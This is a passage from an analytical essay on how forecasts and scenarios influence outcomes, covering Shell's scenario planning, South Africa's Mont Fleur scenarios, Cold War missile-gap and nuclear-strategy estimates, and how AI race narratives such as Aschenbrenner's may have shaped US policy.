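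The planners' papers show that they hoped to influence people outside Shell. Shell sent its first batch of scenarios to British and American policymakers to alert them to the threat from OPEC. Between 1971 and 1974 the planners looked for disagreements within OPEC that Shell could exploit. After 1974 they turned towards cooperation, and by the mid-1980s they hoped to write scenarios with senior managers from the Gulf states' national oil companies. In a 1979 document, the planners recommended involving local people early in discussions about drilling and other large projects, so that they would feel they were "creating their own future", and conceded that some might find this "manipulative". Two Shell economists and a colleague wrote more openly in *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (Cornelius, Romani and Van de Putte, 2005) that firms know "anticipating and shaping the future"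 to be critically important.

This is strong evidence of what Shell's planners wanted and fairly good evidence of who received their work, but weak evidence that anyone changed course. OPEC did lose much of its power over prices in the 1980s, as Shell had hoped, but high prices had by then reduced demand and made it profitable to pump oil in places like the North Sea. Those forces would have weakened OPEC even if Shell had never written a scenario. Andersson's evidence also has gaps. Many of the papers are unsigned and undated, and a confidential 1988 Shell report on the greenhouse effect is missing from the archive.

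### Public scenarios with a preferred future

Shell later published energy scenarios, usually without favoring any of them. In 2008, however, its chief executive, Jeroen van der Veer, said that the company preferred *Blueprints* to *Scramble*. In *Scramble*, governments compete to secure fuel and put off difficult decisions about the climate. In *Blueprints*, local and national efforts spread and a price on carbon emissions takes hold. In 2018 Shell published *Sky*, a hopeful scenario in which the world's energy system reaches net-zero carbon emissions by 2070, in line with the Paris climate agreement.

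*Blueprints* only partly fits the pattern that Andersson describes, because its better future depends on governments putting a price on carbon. In 2015 Shell and five other oil companies signed a letter asking governments to do this, and Western Confluence's *An oil major considers possible futures to prepare for a changing world* suggests scenario planning as one explanation. The letter came after *Blueprints*, but Shell had supported emissions trading before 2008, so *Blueprints* may have expressed an existing policy. The other five companies also signed, although *Blueprints* wasn't theirs. A carbon price suited companies that sold a lot of natural gas, which emits less carbon than coal, and this would explain all six signatures.

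Shell attached disclaimers to these scenarios, saying that they were not forecasts or business plans and that investors should not rely on them. With *Sky*, a hopeful scenario, it added that it had no immediate plans to move to a net-zero business over its investment horizon of 10 to 20 years. A preferred scenario is most likely to be self-fulfilling if its publisher helps to carry it out, and Shell, one of the world's largest oil companies, was telling investors not to count on its help.

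Critics object that such scenarios make continued fossil fuel use look natural. In *Sky*, the world still burns oil and gas in 2070 and relies on thousands of plants that capture carbon dioxide, though very few such plants existed in 2018. A minister who accepts this as the realistic path to the Paris goal has less reason to stop new drilling now. Andersson's findings in the archive give the criticism some support. She found almost nothing in the scenario papers from before the late 1980s about how burning fossil fuels affects the atmosphere, although the planners wrote a good deal about protests against drilling. But she found no evidence that Shell used the scenarios to cast doubt on climate science.

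In Shell's defence, the world does depend heavily on oil and gas, and a scenario in which they vanished quickly would have seemed unrealistic to many readers. It would be hard to show that Shell's scenarios prolonged that dependence. Governments that had never heard of *Sky* also licensed new oilfields. Other organisations also published energy scenarios with a large role for carbon capture, so a policy that relied on carbon capture would not be evidence of Shell's influence in particular.

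### Four stories for South Africa

Galer (2004), who had worked as a scenario planner in industry, explains in *Scenarios of change in South Africa* that a company usually treats its scenarios as conditions it must prepare for, whereas a nation can choose between some of its futures. The Mont Fleur exercise of 1991–92 applied Shell's method to such a choice while South Africans were negotiating the end of apartheid.

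The Mont Fleur scenario exercise began when the economist Pieter le Roux, of the University of the Western Cape, was asked to organise another conference on the economy. He instead assembled a team of 22, working with the political scientist Vincent Maphai. The team included members of the African National Congress (ANC), which was about to win power, and the smaller Pan Africanist Congress, as well as trade unionists, academics and business people. Adam Kahane of Shell's London office led the discussions, and a German political foundation and the Swiss development agency paid for them. The team met three times, for three days each, at the Mont Fleur conference centre.

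Global Business Network's *The Mont Fleur Scenarios* (1992) reprints the results with a later introduction by Kahane. The participants started with 30 stories and discarded those they found implausible, including one in which the Chinese Red Army helped to liberate the country. This left nine, which they narrowed to four based on three questions. If negotiations fail, the white government holds on to power (*Ostrich*). If negotiations succeed but the transition is slow and full of vetoes, a weak coalition achieves little and investors stay away (*Lame Duck*). If the new government takes over quickly but spends far more than it can afford, a short boom ends in economic collapse, probably followed by authoritarian rule (*Icarus*). If it takes over quickly and spends carefully, growth starts slowly and lasts (*Flight of the Flamingos*).

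The team said it was offering possible futures, not a blueprint, and its members disagreed about whether socialism or freer markets should follow *Flamingos*. But the other three stories are warnings, and *Flamingos* was clearly the future the team wanted. It tried to make that future more likely with a 14-page newspaper insert, a 30-minute video and presentations to more than 50 groups, including the national executives of the ANC and the Pan Africanist Congress, and the governing National Party.

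The scenarios' names caught on. Kahane mentions a church sermon that urged people to be Flamingos and a caller to a rural radio programme who worried about Lame Duck. The president, F. W. de Klerk, reportedly said, "I am not an Ostrich." The team had foreseen a breakdown in negotiations when it wrote *Ostrich*, only ten days after white voters overwhelmingly backed the talks in March 1992. The talks broke down in the following months, before the newspaper insert appeared, so publishing the scenario could not have caused the breakdown.

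### Did Mont Fleur change economic policy?

The larger claim is that *Icarus* helped dissuade the ANC from heavy public spending. Many on the left had assumed that a democratic government could end poverty quickly with public money, but in *Icarus* some of the left's own economists warned against trying this. In 1996 the ANC-led government adopted a programme called Growth, Employment and Redistribution (GEAR), which favoured low deficits, privatisation and wage restraint.

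The link between the readers and the policy is unusually strong. Trevor Manuel, who headed the ANC's economic planning department, and Tito Mboweni, who worked in it, were both on the Mont Fleur team. Manuel was finance minister when the government adopted GEAR, and Mboweni later ran the central bank. In a passage from a book by Kahane, reproduced by Thought Leader, Manuel says there was a line from Mont Fleur to GEAR, though not a straight one. A study for the United Nations Development Programme, described by Galer, also relies mostly on participants' memories. Its researchers concluded that one could call the project "a spectacular success", and also that South Africa was full of such forums at the time.

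It is much less clear what Manuel and Mboweni would have done otherwise. The ANC's thinking was already changing. Nelson Mandela began to retreat from nationalisation in early 1992, after business people and politicians at the World Economic Forum in Davos told him that it would frighten off investors. The insert had not yet appeared, but the team had met twice, and its private discussions may have played some part. Ansari gives two other explanations for the ANC's turn to the market. One is that any government in its position would have needed foreign capital and had to reassure the people who supplied it. The other is that business and international lenders had spent years winning over ANC officials through policy discussions. A critic could count Mont Fleur as one of those discussions, though a left-of-centre group had started it.

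GEAR had more immediate causes. According to Bond's *Social Contract Scenarios*, the government adopted it after a currency crash in 1996, and most of the 15 economists who devised it came from bodies such as the World Bank, the central bank and the Development Bank of Southern Africa. The finance ministry rejected higher spending, arguing that it would bring only a brief boost and then a balance-of-payments crisis. This is the plot of *Icarus*, but economists who had watched similar booms collapse in Latin America also routinely gave the same warning.

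Other South African exercises had the same message as Mont Fleur. In 1986 the mining company Anglo American began presenting a "High Road" of negotiation and growth and a "Low Road" of decline to audiences that eventually totalled 25,000 to 30,000 people. Two financial companies, Nedcor and Old Mutual, presented their own scenarios to more than 45,000 people in 1991 and 1992, and warned of a weak populist government. Pierre Wack, by then retired from Shell, advised on both. Kahane himself says the ideas in the Mont Fleur stories were not new, so GEAR contains no detail that could have come only from Mont Fleur. Countries with no such exercise, including India and Poland, also turned towards markets in the early 1990s.

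Critics of the scenarios often credit them with more power than this evidence supports. Bond, who thinks that GEAR betrayed the poor, says the scenario exercises and the accompanying deals succeeded in "coercing compromise". Galer quotes others who saw an "ideological bombardment" by management gurus. People who think a policy was a mistake have a reason to believe that someone talked the government into it, just as participants have a reason to remember their workshops as historic. Mont Fleur probably gave politicians who were already moving towards fiscal caution a respectable left-wing argument and some memorable names for it. That would have helped them persuade colleagues, which is a smaller effect than changing the country's course.

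Daily Maverick credits *Flamingos* with foreseeing the fiscal prudence and growth of the Mandela and Mbeki years "with some accuracy". The scenario was right about prudence, but the team had also expected growth to average close to 5 per cent a year from 1992 to 2002, with the incomes of the poor rising fastest. Growth did not reach 5 per cent in any of those years. Manuel and Mboweni could carry out the government policies in the scenario, but the rest depended on investors, most of whom had not taken part at Mont Fleur.

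## What Cold War nuclear strategy shows

For forty years, American and Soviet officials searched speeches, leaks, published doctrine and stolen documents for signs of what the other side intended, including whether it was planning an attack. Readers of Shell's scenarios did not have this worry. Archives on both sides are now partly open, so historians can sometimes compare what one government feared with what the other was planning.

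### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In November the Security Resources Panel (1957), a group of outside experts known as the Gaither committee, gave President Eisenhower a secret report on protecting Americans from nuclear attack. The committee thought the best protection was the threat of retaliation, which depended on the bombers of Strategic Air Command. It warned that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy almost all of those bombers on the ground. It proposed raising the planned first force of American ICBMs from 80 to 600. It estimated that its most urgent measures would cost $19 billion over five years, and that air defences and fallout shelters to protect civilians would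 cost another $25 billion. The defence budget was then $38 billion a year.

The report's main points soon leaked to the newspapers, and many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union was about to have far more ICBMs than the United States, a view the intelligence agencies shared for a time.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force around mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | possibly 500 missiles |
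| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Historians' later count | 4 missiles |

The three estimates come from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), an internal review of what went wrong. The historians Fred Kaplan and John Prados gave the final count in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, a public discussion with several specialists.

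American analysts had good evidence about Soviet missile tests but almost none about production or deployment. They decided that a lack of evidence for deployed missiles did not rule them out, which was reasonable but made their forecasts very hard to disprove. Something similar had happened a year or two earlier. In 1956 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 500 long-range bombers by 1961. When CIA economists showed that Soviet factories could not be building them that fast, many officials concluded that the Soviet Union had switched to missiles but, as Kaplan points out, kept the figure of 500.

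British analysts, working from much the same raw intelligence, made more accurate estimates of the Soviet ICBM force, so the American error probably owed a good deal to American assumptions. (The British did poorly on medium-range missiles, which the Americans estimated fairly well.) Interests mattered too, since the US Air Force would have received most of the money for an American response. In 1960 it expected about 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50, according to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

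Much of the public alarm came from comparing the missiles the Soviet Union *could* build with those the United States *planned* to build. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, it was only in January 1960 that the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that the estimates would now describe what the Soviet Union would probably do. The alarm continued. Prados recalls that when the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, refused to give senators the latest figures, Senator Stuart Symington asked him to divide 36 by 12. When Dulles answered, the *New York Times* reported that he had conceded a three-to-one Soviet lead.

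Satellite photographs settled the question of how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had. The first successful Corona satellite mission, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the country than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights. In June 1961 the CIA (1961) still saw reasons for "considerable uncertainty" about Soviet ICBMs. By September the agencies had enough satellite coverage to cut their estimate to 10 to 25 launchers, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Air Force intelligence dissented and put the number at about 50.

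### What the missile gap changed

The forecasts clearly affected American politics. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and later joked on a secret White House tape that he was one of the "patriotic and misguided" people who had spread the myth. Their effect on the number of missiles is less clear. Bird and Bird credit the Soviet successes of 1957 with new or faster funding for about a dozen American strategic weapons programmes. But a year after Sputnik, Wohlstetter (1958) complained in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that little remained of the shock beyond a slight increase in the production schedule for bombers and missiles.

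The largest build-up came after senior officials had stopped believing in the missile gap. Kaplan dates their change of mind to about March 1961, although the official estimates did not reflect it until September. The new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, chose to build 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs when he prepared his first budget. The White House had wanted 600, the Joint Chiefs of Staff 2,000 and Strategic Air Command 10,000. Kennedy asked why the country needed so many. The historian Tim Naftali says the answer was political, because nobody wanted to be responsible if the Soviet Union began a large programme and pulled ahead four years later. The forecast may therefore still have raised the number of missiles after senior officials stopped believing it, because it had shaped what voters, Congress and the armed forces would accept.

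Nikita Khrushchev knew that the Soviet Union was behind the United States. Naftali, who has used records of the Soviet leadership's meetings, says that in late 1959 Khrushchev decided to concentrate military spending on missiles that would take years to develop and to cut conventional forces, leaving more money for consumer goods. He hid this weakness by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why he exaggerated, he replied that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. Khrushchev had a way to check whether they did, because William Whalen, a Soviet spy who worked for the Joint Chiefs, had access to the American estimates.

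The bluff backfired by encouraging the United States to build more missiles. It also left Khrushchev exposed once the Americans could see how many he really had. In October 1961 Kennedy had the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, give a speech announcing that the United States was well ahead. Reeves writes in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises* that Kennedy edited the speech "line by line and number by number". Naftali thinks it helped cause the Cuban missile crisis a year later, because Khrushchev could no longer deter the United States with missiles he didn't have and began putting pressure on it around the world instead. The records of what Khrushchev told his colleagues make this plausible. But Naftali also says that Khrushchev had many reasons for what he did in 1962, and that nobody can know whether a private message would have worked better.

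The evidence that the American build-up caused the Soviet one is weaker. According to the September 1961 estimate, Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs while they worked on better ones, and they eventually wanted several hundred launchers. If so, they were planning a large force before Kennedy took office, though his 1,000 missiles may have made it larger. By 1972, when the first agreement to limit strategic arms froze the numbers, the Soviet Union had about 1,600 ICBM launchers built or under construction and the United States had 1,054.

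The forecast of a large Soviet missile lead in 1961 was wrong, but not because people acted on it. The Soviet Union had only four ICBMs that year because its first model was impractical, and it would probably have had four whatever the Gaither committee wrote.

### A warning about bombers on the ground

Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND, had worried about the vulnerability of American bombers since 1951, when the Air Force asked for a study of where to base them. Existing plans relied heavily on overseas airfields, from which bombers could easily reach the Soviet Union. Bases that close were also easier for the Soviets to attack. In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) weighed each kind of base's distance from its targets and supplies against the distance from which the enemy could attack it. They recommended keeping the bombers in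 the United States and using foreign airfields mainly for refuelling. The Air Force largely adopted this recommendation after a long series of briefings.

Bomber bases in the United States were also vulnerable. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950s and 1960s* (1956) recommended 50 linked measures to give the bombers more warning, get more of them into the air and help the force recover after an attack. No single measure would be enough. RAND's earlier *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* had noted that protection that worked against early ballistic missiles, which had limited accuracy and payload, might fail against manned bombers.

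Wohlstetter went public partly because he was frustrated with the Air Force. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959, he attacked the common belief that neither side would dare to use nuclear weapons if both had them. He argued that to deter an attack, a country's weapons must be affordable to keep ready in peacetime and able to survive the enemy's first strike. Someone must also be alive to order retaliation and able to send the order. The remaining weapons must reach enemy territory, get past its defences and destroy their targets despite any shelters. If 950 of a country's 1,000 bombers are destroyed on the ground, its force deters only as well as the 50 that are left, which will probably meet an alerted enemy.

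Within a few years the United States had a nuclear force much more likely to survive an attack. About a third of its bombers stood ready to take off within 15 minutes, the first submarine armed with Polaris missiles went on patrol in November 1960, and Minuteman missiles entered underground silos in 1962. Wohlstetter does not deserve all the credit, because the Navy was developing Polaris well before his article came out, and the Gaither committee had recommended keeping bombers on alert, dispersing and sheltering them, and speeding up Polaris. The US Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production (1976) ranked the Gaither report and Wohlstetter's article among the most influential American strategic documents of the era, but that ranking does not show what would have happened without them. The evidence that the basing study influenced policy is stronger, because it answered a specific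 question for the officials who would decide it, and they changed an existing plan.

It is also unclear how great a danger the warning averted. Critics at the time, such as the British physicist Patrick Blackett, thought the balance was much less delicate than Wohlstetter claimed. Four Soviet ICBMs could not have destroyed the American bomber force in 1961. The change was still useful, because a government that expects to lose its weapons in a surprise attack is under pressure to use them first. A force that can survive such an attack removes much of that pressure without giving the other side a new reason to fear attack. In the earlier invented race game, raising the payoff for holding back while the other side races from 0 to 1.5 lowers the trust needed for restraint from two-thirds to one-third.

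Not every reader drew this conclusion. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a 1959 commentary on the article, accepted that the force left after an attack was what counted, but argued that American strength "must be overwhelming — not marginal". Wohlstetter's reasoning could also justify a larger force, since one way to have more bombers left is to start with more. But a very large force would look much more threatening to Moscow than a well-protected one.

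### "No cities"

In a speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan, on 16 June 1962, McNamara publicly described how the United States would fight a nuclear war. It would mainly target the enemy's military forces, not civilians. It would keep enough weapons in reserve to destroy Soviet cities later, which would give Soviet leaders "the strongest imaginable incentive to refrain from striking our own cities". He had given NATO ministers a secret version of the speech in Athens six weeks earlier.

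The doctrine could only work as intended if Soviet leaders read it and responded in kind, but they read it as a threat. The Soviet Union had few missiles, mostly unprotected, and its leaders had recently learned from the Gilpatric speech that the Americans knew this. Attacking missiles achieves little after they have been fired, so aiming at Soviet missiles made most sense for a country that intended to strike first. McNamara denied that the United States intended to do so, but he could not prove it. According to the historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Tim Naftali, Khrushchev told his colleagues that the doctrine's real purpose was to get people used to the idea of nuclear war. Marshal Sokolovsky, a leading Soviet military writer, publicly dismissed the idea of fighting a nuclear war by such rules, and the Soviet government never agreed to spare cities.

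Khrushchev and his colleagues decided to send missiles to Cuba in late May, three weeks before the Ann Arbor speech, so the dates do not support accounts that link the two. They might have heard of the secret Athens speech by then, but better-documented grievances, including Gilpatric's speech, American missiles in Turkey and the threat of an American invasion of Cuba, are enough to explain the decision.

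The speech had a clearer effect in Washington, where the Air Force, though not its intended audience, used the doctrine to support requests for larger forces. A strategy of destroying military targets sets no limit on the size of those forces, because each new Soviet missile justifies at least one more American missile to destroy it. Within about a year McNamara was backing away from the doctrine. He began to judge the size of the American force by "assured destruction", the ability to devastate the Soviet Union even after absorbing a first strike, which limited how many weapons the country needed.

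### RYAN and Able Archer

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told his officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. He ordered Operation RYAN (from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack"), a worldwide search for signs of a surprise attack. Much of what the public knows about it comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence. He later published some of the instructions with the historian Christopher Andrew.

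The instructions told officers in London to watch for lights burning late in government offices, unusual numbers of official cars, and rising demand for donated blood. They were also told to check whether the price of blood was going up, although British donors give it free. Gordievsky said that he and his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming. But Moscow had asked for alarming signs, so they reported them, and their superiors treated the reports as confirmation. American analysts in 1958 had explained away a lack of evidence, but the KGB went further by setting up a system that produced the evidence it asked for.

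From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO headquarters staff rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Relations with the Soviet Union were already very bad. In March, President Reagan had called it an "evil empire" and announced a programme to shoot down ballistic missiles. In September, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. New American missiles were due in West Germany within weeks of the exercise. During Able Archer, the Soviet Union put aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert and prepared some of them for nuclear use. Leonard Perroots, the American air force's intelligence chief in Europe, noticed part of this activity and advised against raising Western alert levels. In a 1990 report, secret until 2015, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the United States might have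 unintentionally put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger".

Other historians think this is greatly overstated. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), argues that Soviet leaders did not believe an attack was imminent, that RYAN was still under construction in 1983, and that the military response was limited. Rainer Rupp, who spied for East Germany at NATO headquarters, has said he told his handlers that NATO was not preparing to attack. American intelligence also concluded in May 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war.

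Miles is probably right that the world was not hours from war. An alert at some airfields is much weaker evidence of a leader's beliefs than a record of what he said, and no such record shows that Andropov, by then general secretary and seriously ill, expected an attack that week. RYAN could still have been dangerous even if nobody at the top fully believed its reports, because the KGB had built a way of making an assumption look like evidence, and some leader might have acted on that evidence in a real crisis.

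News of Soviet fears may also have eased tensions. A week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that Soviet leaders seemed so afraid of attack that someone should tell them the United States had no such intention. In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech. He had already written privately to Soviet leaders before the war scare, so it may only have strengthened an existing wish for talks.

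### Did each side's build-up cause the other's?

McNamara gave the best-known general account of the arms race in a speech in San Francisco in September 1967. He said that whatever the two sides intended, each would react when the other built up its forces, and that this "action-reaction phenomenon" fuelled the race. He used his own decisions as an example. In 1961 the Soviet Union had few ICBMs but could have built many, and he enlarged the US arsenal as insurance, although he had no evidence that the Soviets planned to build them. He said the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. By the time of the speech, the Soviet Union had begun to catch up. McNamara ended the speech by announcing that the United States would build a limited missile defence.

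If McNamara was right, exaggerated forecasts help to bring about the threat they describe. The United States overestimates Soviet forces and builds too much, and the Soviet Union then builds more in response. Wohlstetter tested the first step in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974). He compared the forecasts of Soviet bombers and missiles that American defence secretaries had given Congress since the early 1960s with what the Soviet Union later deployed. He found that the forecasts had usually been too low, with even the high end of the range exceeding the actual number in only nine of 51 cases. American spending on strategic forces, adjusted for inflation, had also fallen well below its earlier peak.

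This is a strong objection to the claim that exaggerated forecasts drove the whole arms race. The missile gap was a real exaggeration, but it lasted only about four years, and the analysts who had been wrong about it may have overcorrected. But Wohlstetter's figures do not show that the Soviet Union ignored what the United States was doing. If Soviet planners reacted strongly to the 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and American forecasters did not allow for this, the forecasts would have been too low. Either a strong Soviet reaction or a Soviet programme that had nothing to do with the United States could therefore explain the underestimates.

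The US slowdown is better evidence. The United States stopped adding ICBMs in 1967, but the Soviet Union kept building long after it had caught up. Harold Brown, defence secretary under President Carter, later said, "When we build, they build; when we cut, they build." The Soviet armed forces and weapons ministries had their own reasons to want more missiles, and Soviet leaders did not want to be as weak again as they had been in 1962. The two sides probably did react to each other to some extent, but with long delays, and both had much momentum of their own. A forecast that raises one side's spending may provoke the other, and correcting the forecast will not necessarily undo the effect.

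In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis described two models of how an adversary responds to firmness. In the spiral model, both states mainly want security, but each takes the other's defences as preparation for attack, so threats make things worse and reassurance helps. In the deterrence model, one state wants to expand and is looking for weakness, so reassurance invites aggression and threats prevent it. The First World War is the usual example of a spiral, and the years before the Second World War are the usual example of a failure to deter. The two models imply opposite policies, and a government has to choose between them without knowing the other side's intentions.

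A published threat assessment that exaggerates a rival's hostility is self-fulfilling under the spiral model, but could be a successful warning under the deterrence model. Jervis did not think that either model fitted every case, and the Cold War fits neither perfectly. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) concluded that the Soviet Union used military power both to defend its system and to support its expansion. Khrushchev was afraid of an American attack, as the spiral model assumes, but he also used imaginary missiles to demand concessions over Berlin, as the deterrence model assumes. Americans were right that he wanted to push them back. Most American analysts at the time also assumed that he was seeking the ability to win by a first strike, but Soviet records show that he was not.

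### From missiles to AI

The comparison between AI and Cold War nuclear strategy is popular, and in some ways close. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, likens the current period to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, and warns that China may fear an attack before it can catch up. A book by an executive at the software company Palantir proposes mobilising American industry and filling the armed forces with AI, and Ferguson asks what impression it will leave on "its most important audience", the readers on the other side. He also thinks newspapers exaggerated the role of AI in the American air campaign against Iran in 2026, but that the reports still frightened America's adversaries. Ferguson infers Chinese fears mostly from the military situation and offers little evidence of what Chinese leaders think. American analysts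 inferred Soviet intentions in much the same way and got them partly wrong.

In the 1950s the weaker side exaggerated its missile force to discourage an attack, whereas now American AI companies are ahead and advertise their lead. Ferguson reports that in May 2026 Anthropic publicly urged policymakers "to lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China. For American officials this is an argument for export controls, but a Chinese official could easily read it as a statement of what the United States intends to do with the lead, much as Soviet leaders read "no cities" as a plan to strike first.

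AI companies also have a different role from Cold War contractors. In the 1950s the Air Force had an interest in a large Soviet threat, and its contractors mostly believed what it told them. Gene Poteat, who worked on missile guidance at Bell Telephone Laboratories before joining the CIA, recalled at the Kennedy Library that people in the industry sincerely thought the Soviet Union was ahead. AI companies know more about the technology than the government does, and they profit from policies that favour them. Rendall and colleagues compare their lobbying with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and narrow interests exaggerated foreign threats. They cite research concluding that American-linked actors constructed and promoted almost all of the race narrative about China. The companies' warnings may still be true, but their interests are a reason to look for estimates from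 people who gain nothing from a large threat, as the British and the CIA's economists did.

Such estimates are harder to make for AI. Most of the argument over Soviet missiles ended once satellites had photographed enough of the country for analysts to compare the launchers on the ground with the forecasts. AI cannot be counted so easily, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and tests of what it can do are imprecise. A satellite can find a large data centre but cannot show how capable the models inside it are. Leads also change quickly. When Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems, it expected others to match it within 6 to 18 months, and Ferguson thought that OpenAI might have done so already. A mistaken belief in an AI gap might last longer than the belief in a missile gap did, or a real gap might close before anyone had measured it.

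More openness would help with this, up to a point. Companies release many of their AI models, so foreign governments can test them, whereas Cold War governments could never test each other's missiles. Rendall and colleagues think AI development is not yet as secretive as the nuclear arms race was, though they expect a serious AI race to make it more so. But accurate information does not always reassure the side that is behind. Secrecy let Americans imagine that the Soviets had hundreds of missiles. When Kennedy learned the true numbers, publishing them made Khrushchev feel less safe. An accurate announcement that one country is far ahead in AI could have the same effect.

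## What governments did after reading AI scenarios

Officials seldom say where they got an idea, so anyone tracing a policy back to an AI scenario usually has to work from dates, wording and a few interviews. An official's reading of a scenario is documented if the official has said so. It is an inference if the policy resembles the scenario, and only an assumption if the scenario was famous and the policy came later. Most accounts of how AI scenarios influenced Washington rest on inference or assumption.

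### The case for racing

The best-known case for an American race to superintelligence is Leopold Aschenbrenner's. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he begins with military power, arguing that billions of automated scientists could compress a century of weapons development into less than a decade. He cites the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough. The leader might even be able to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

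Aschenbrenner then argues that China could catch up. In 2024 its models at best matched those of second-tier American labs. But it could make adequate chips, it had built about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total, and it could steal the rest from badly guarded American companies. A dictator with superintelligence could make his rule permanent, because robot soldiers and police would never disobey him.

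His last argument is that the United States might need to pause for six months at a critical moment to make sure it could control its systems, and that it could do so with a two-year lead but not with a two-month one. He calls a treaty "fanciful", because a government that understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand how much it could gain by breaking the treaty first.

Much of this depends on the assumption that China will make an all-out effort to build AGI. Aschenbrenner writes that he does not know the Chinese leadership's intentions, and he discusses what will happen "if and when" it wakes up to AGI, but he thinks the United States should act as though such an effort is coming. In the assurance game described earlier, this means treating the chance of Chinese restraint as near zero, which makes racing the better choice. Defence planners often prepare for the worst case,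 but Beijing can see the preparations. If Chinese planners follow the same rule, both countries will race even if neither wanted to.

In another chapter, *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He called his main claim "not normative, but descriptive", but he also made a recommendation by adding that if the project was inevitable, an early start would be better. His reasoning resembles that of the Marxists in Biggs's parody, who foment the revolution because it is inevitable. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* notes that he "both calls for and expects" the project.

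Rendall and colleagues share two of Katzke and Futerman's objections to such a plan, the risks of a Chinese attack and an American dictator. They add that Aschenbrenner assumes a US government with a comfortable lead would want to use it for safety. A government could instead accept his argument for getting ahead but ignore his main reason for wanting the lead.

Some critics worried about this kind of influence. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, draws on securitisation theory, which holds that an issue becomes a matter of national security when influential people successfully present it as one. Governments then tend to put their own country's security ahead of addressing dangers that all countries share. The post warns that people like Aschenbrenner have influenced earlier securitisations.

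### The call for a Manhattan Project

On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Reuters quoted one commissioner, Jacob Helberg, as saying that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). The commission's report of almost 800 pages mentioned AGI only where it recommended the programme, and gave no evidence for Helberg's claim. Another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, told a hearing that being the first mover on AGI was critical, according to The Washington Times (2024). He and the commission's vice chair were still discussing the proposal in February 2025, in an interview with Axios (*US-China commission pushes race to AGI*, 2025).

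The recommendation came five months after *Situational Awareness* and made the same comparison to the Manhattan Project, so many people inferred that Aschenbrenner had influenced it. In *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), a forum discussion from that week, one commenter called his influence likely, and another said that the background work had begun before he was involved. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study based on more than 100 interviews, people in Silicon Valley had discussed such a project for years, and Aschenbrenner brought the idea into the mainstream.

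Some officials had heard the comparison long before. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officers about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which cites the *New Yorker*. In May 2023 Samuel Hammond called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety in Politico. The atomic bomb is also a well-known precedent. *Situational Awareness* probably made the proposal more respectable, but the commission's wording does not show that its members got the idea from it.

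Other similarities of wording are just as hard to interpret. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the Marine Corps University, says that the "Free World" must win the AGI race. The wording resembles Aschenbrenner's, but Americans used "Free World" throughout the Cold War.

There is better evidence that people near the government read the essay. Lawfare, which covers national security law, published a critique of it within about two months. Ivanka Trump shared it online while her father was running for president. A commenter in the same forum discussion guessed that this may have mattered more than the commission, because Donald Trump cares so much about personal loyalty. But she held no government position, and there is no public record of what he thought of the essay.

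The recommendation had little immediate effect. Two months later, Katzke and Futerman wrote that it had not yet significantly influenced military or industrial policy, and that the dominant view in US politics was still that the country should keep a general technological lead over China. The New Atlantis described Stargate, a plan announced in January 2025 to build enormous data centres, as a step towards a Manhattan Project, but Stargate belongs to private companies.

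### Older sources of the race narrative

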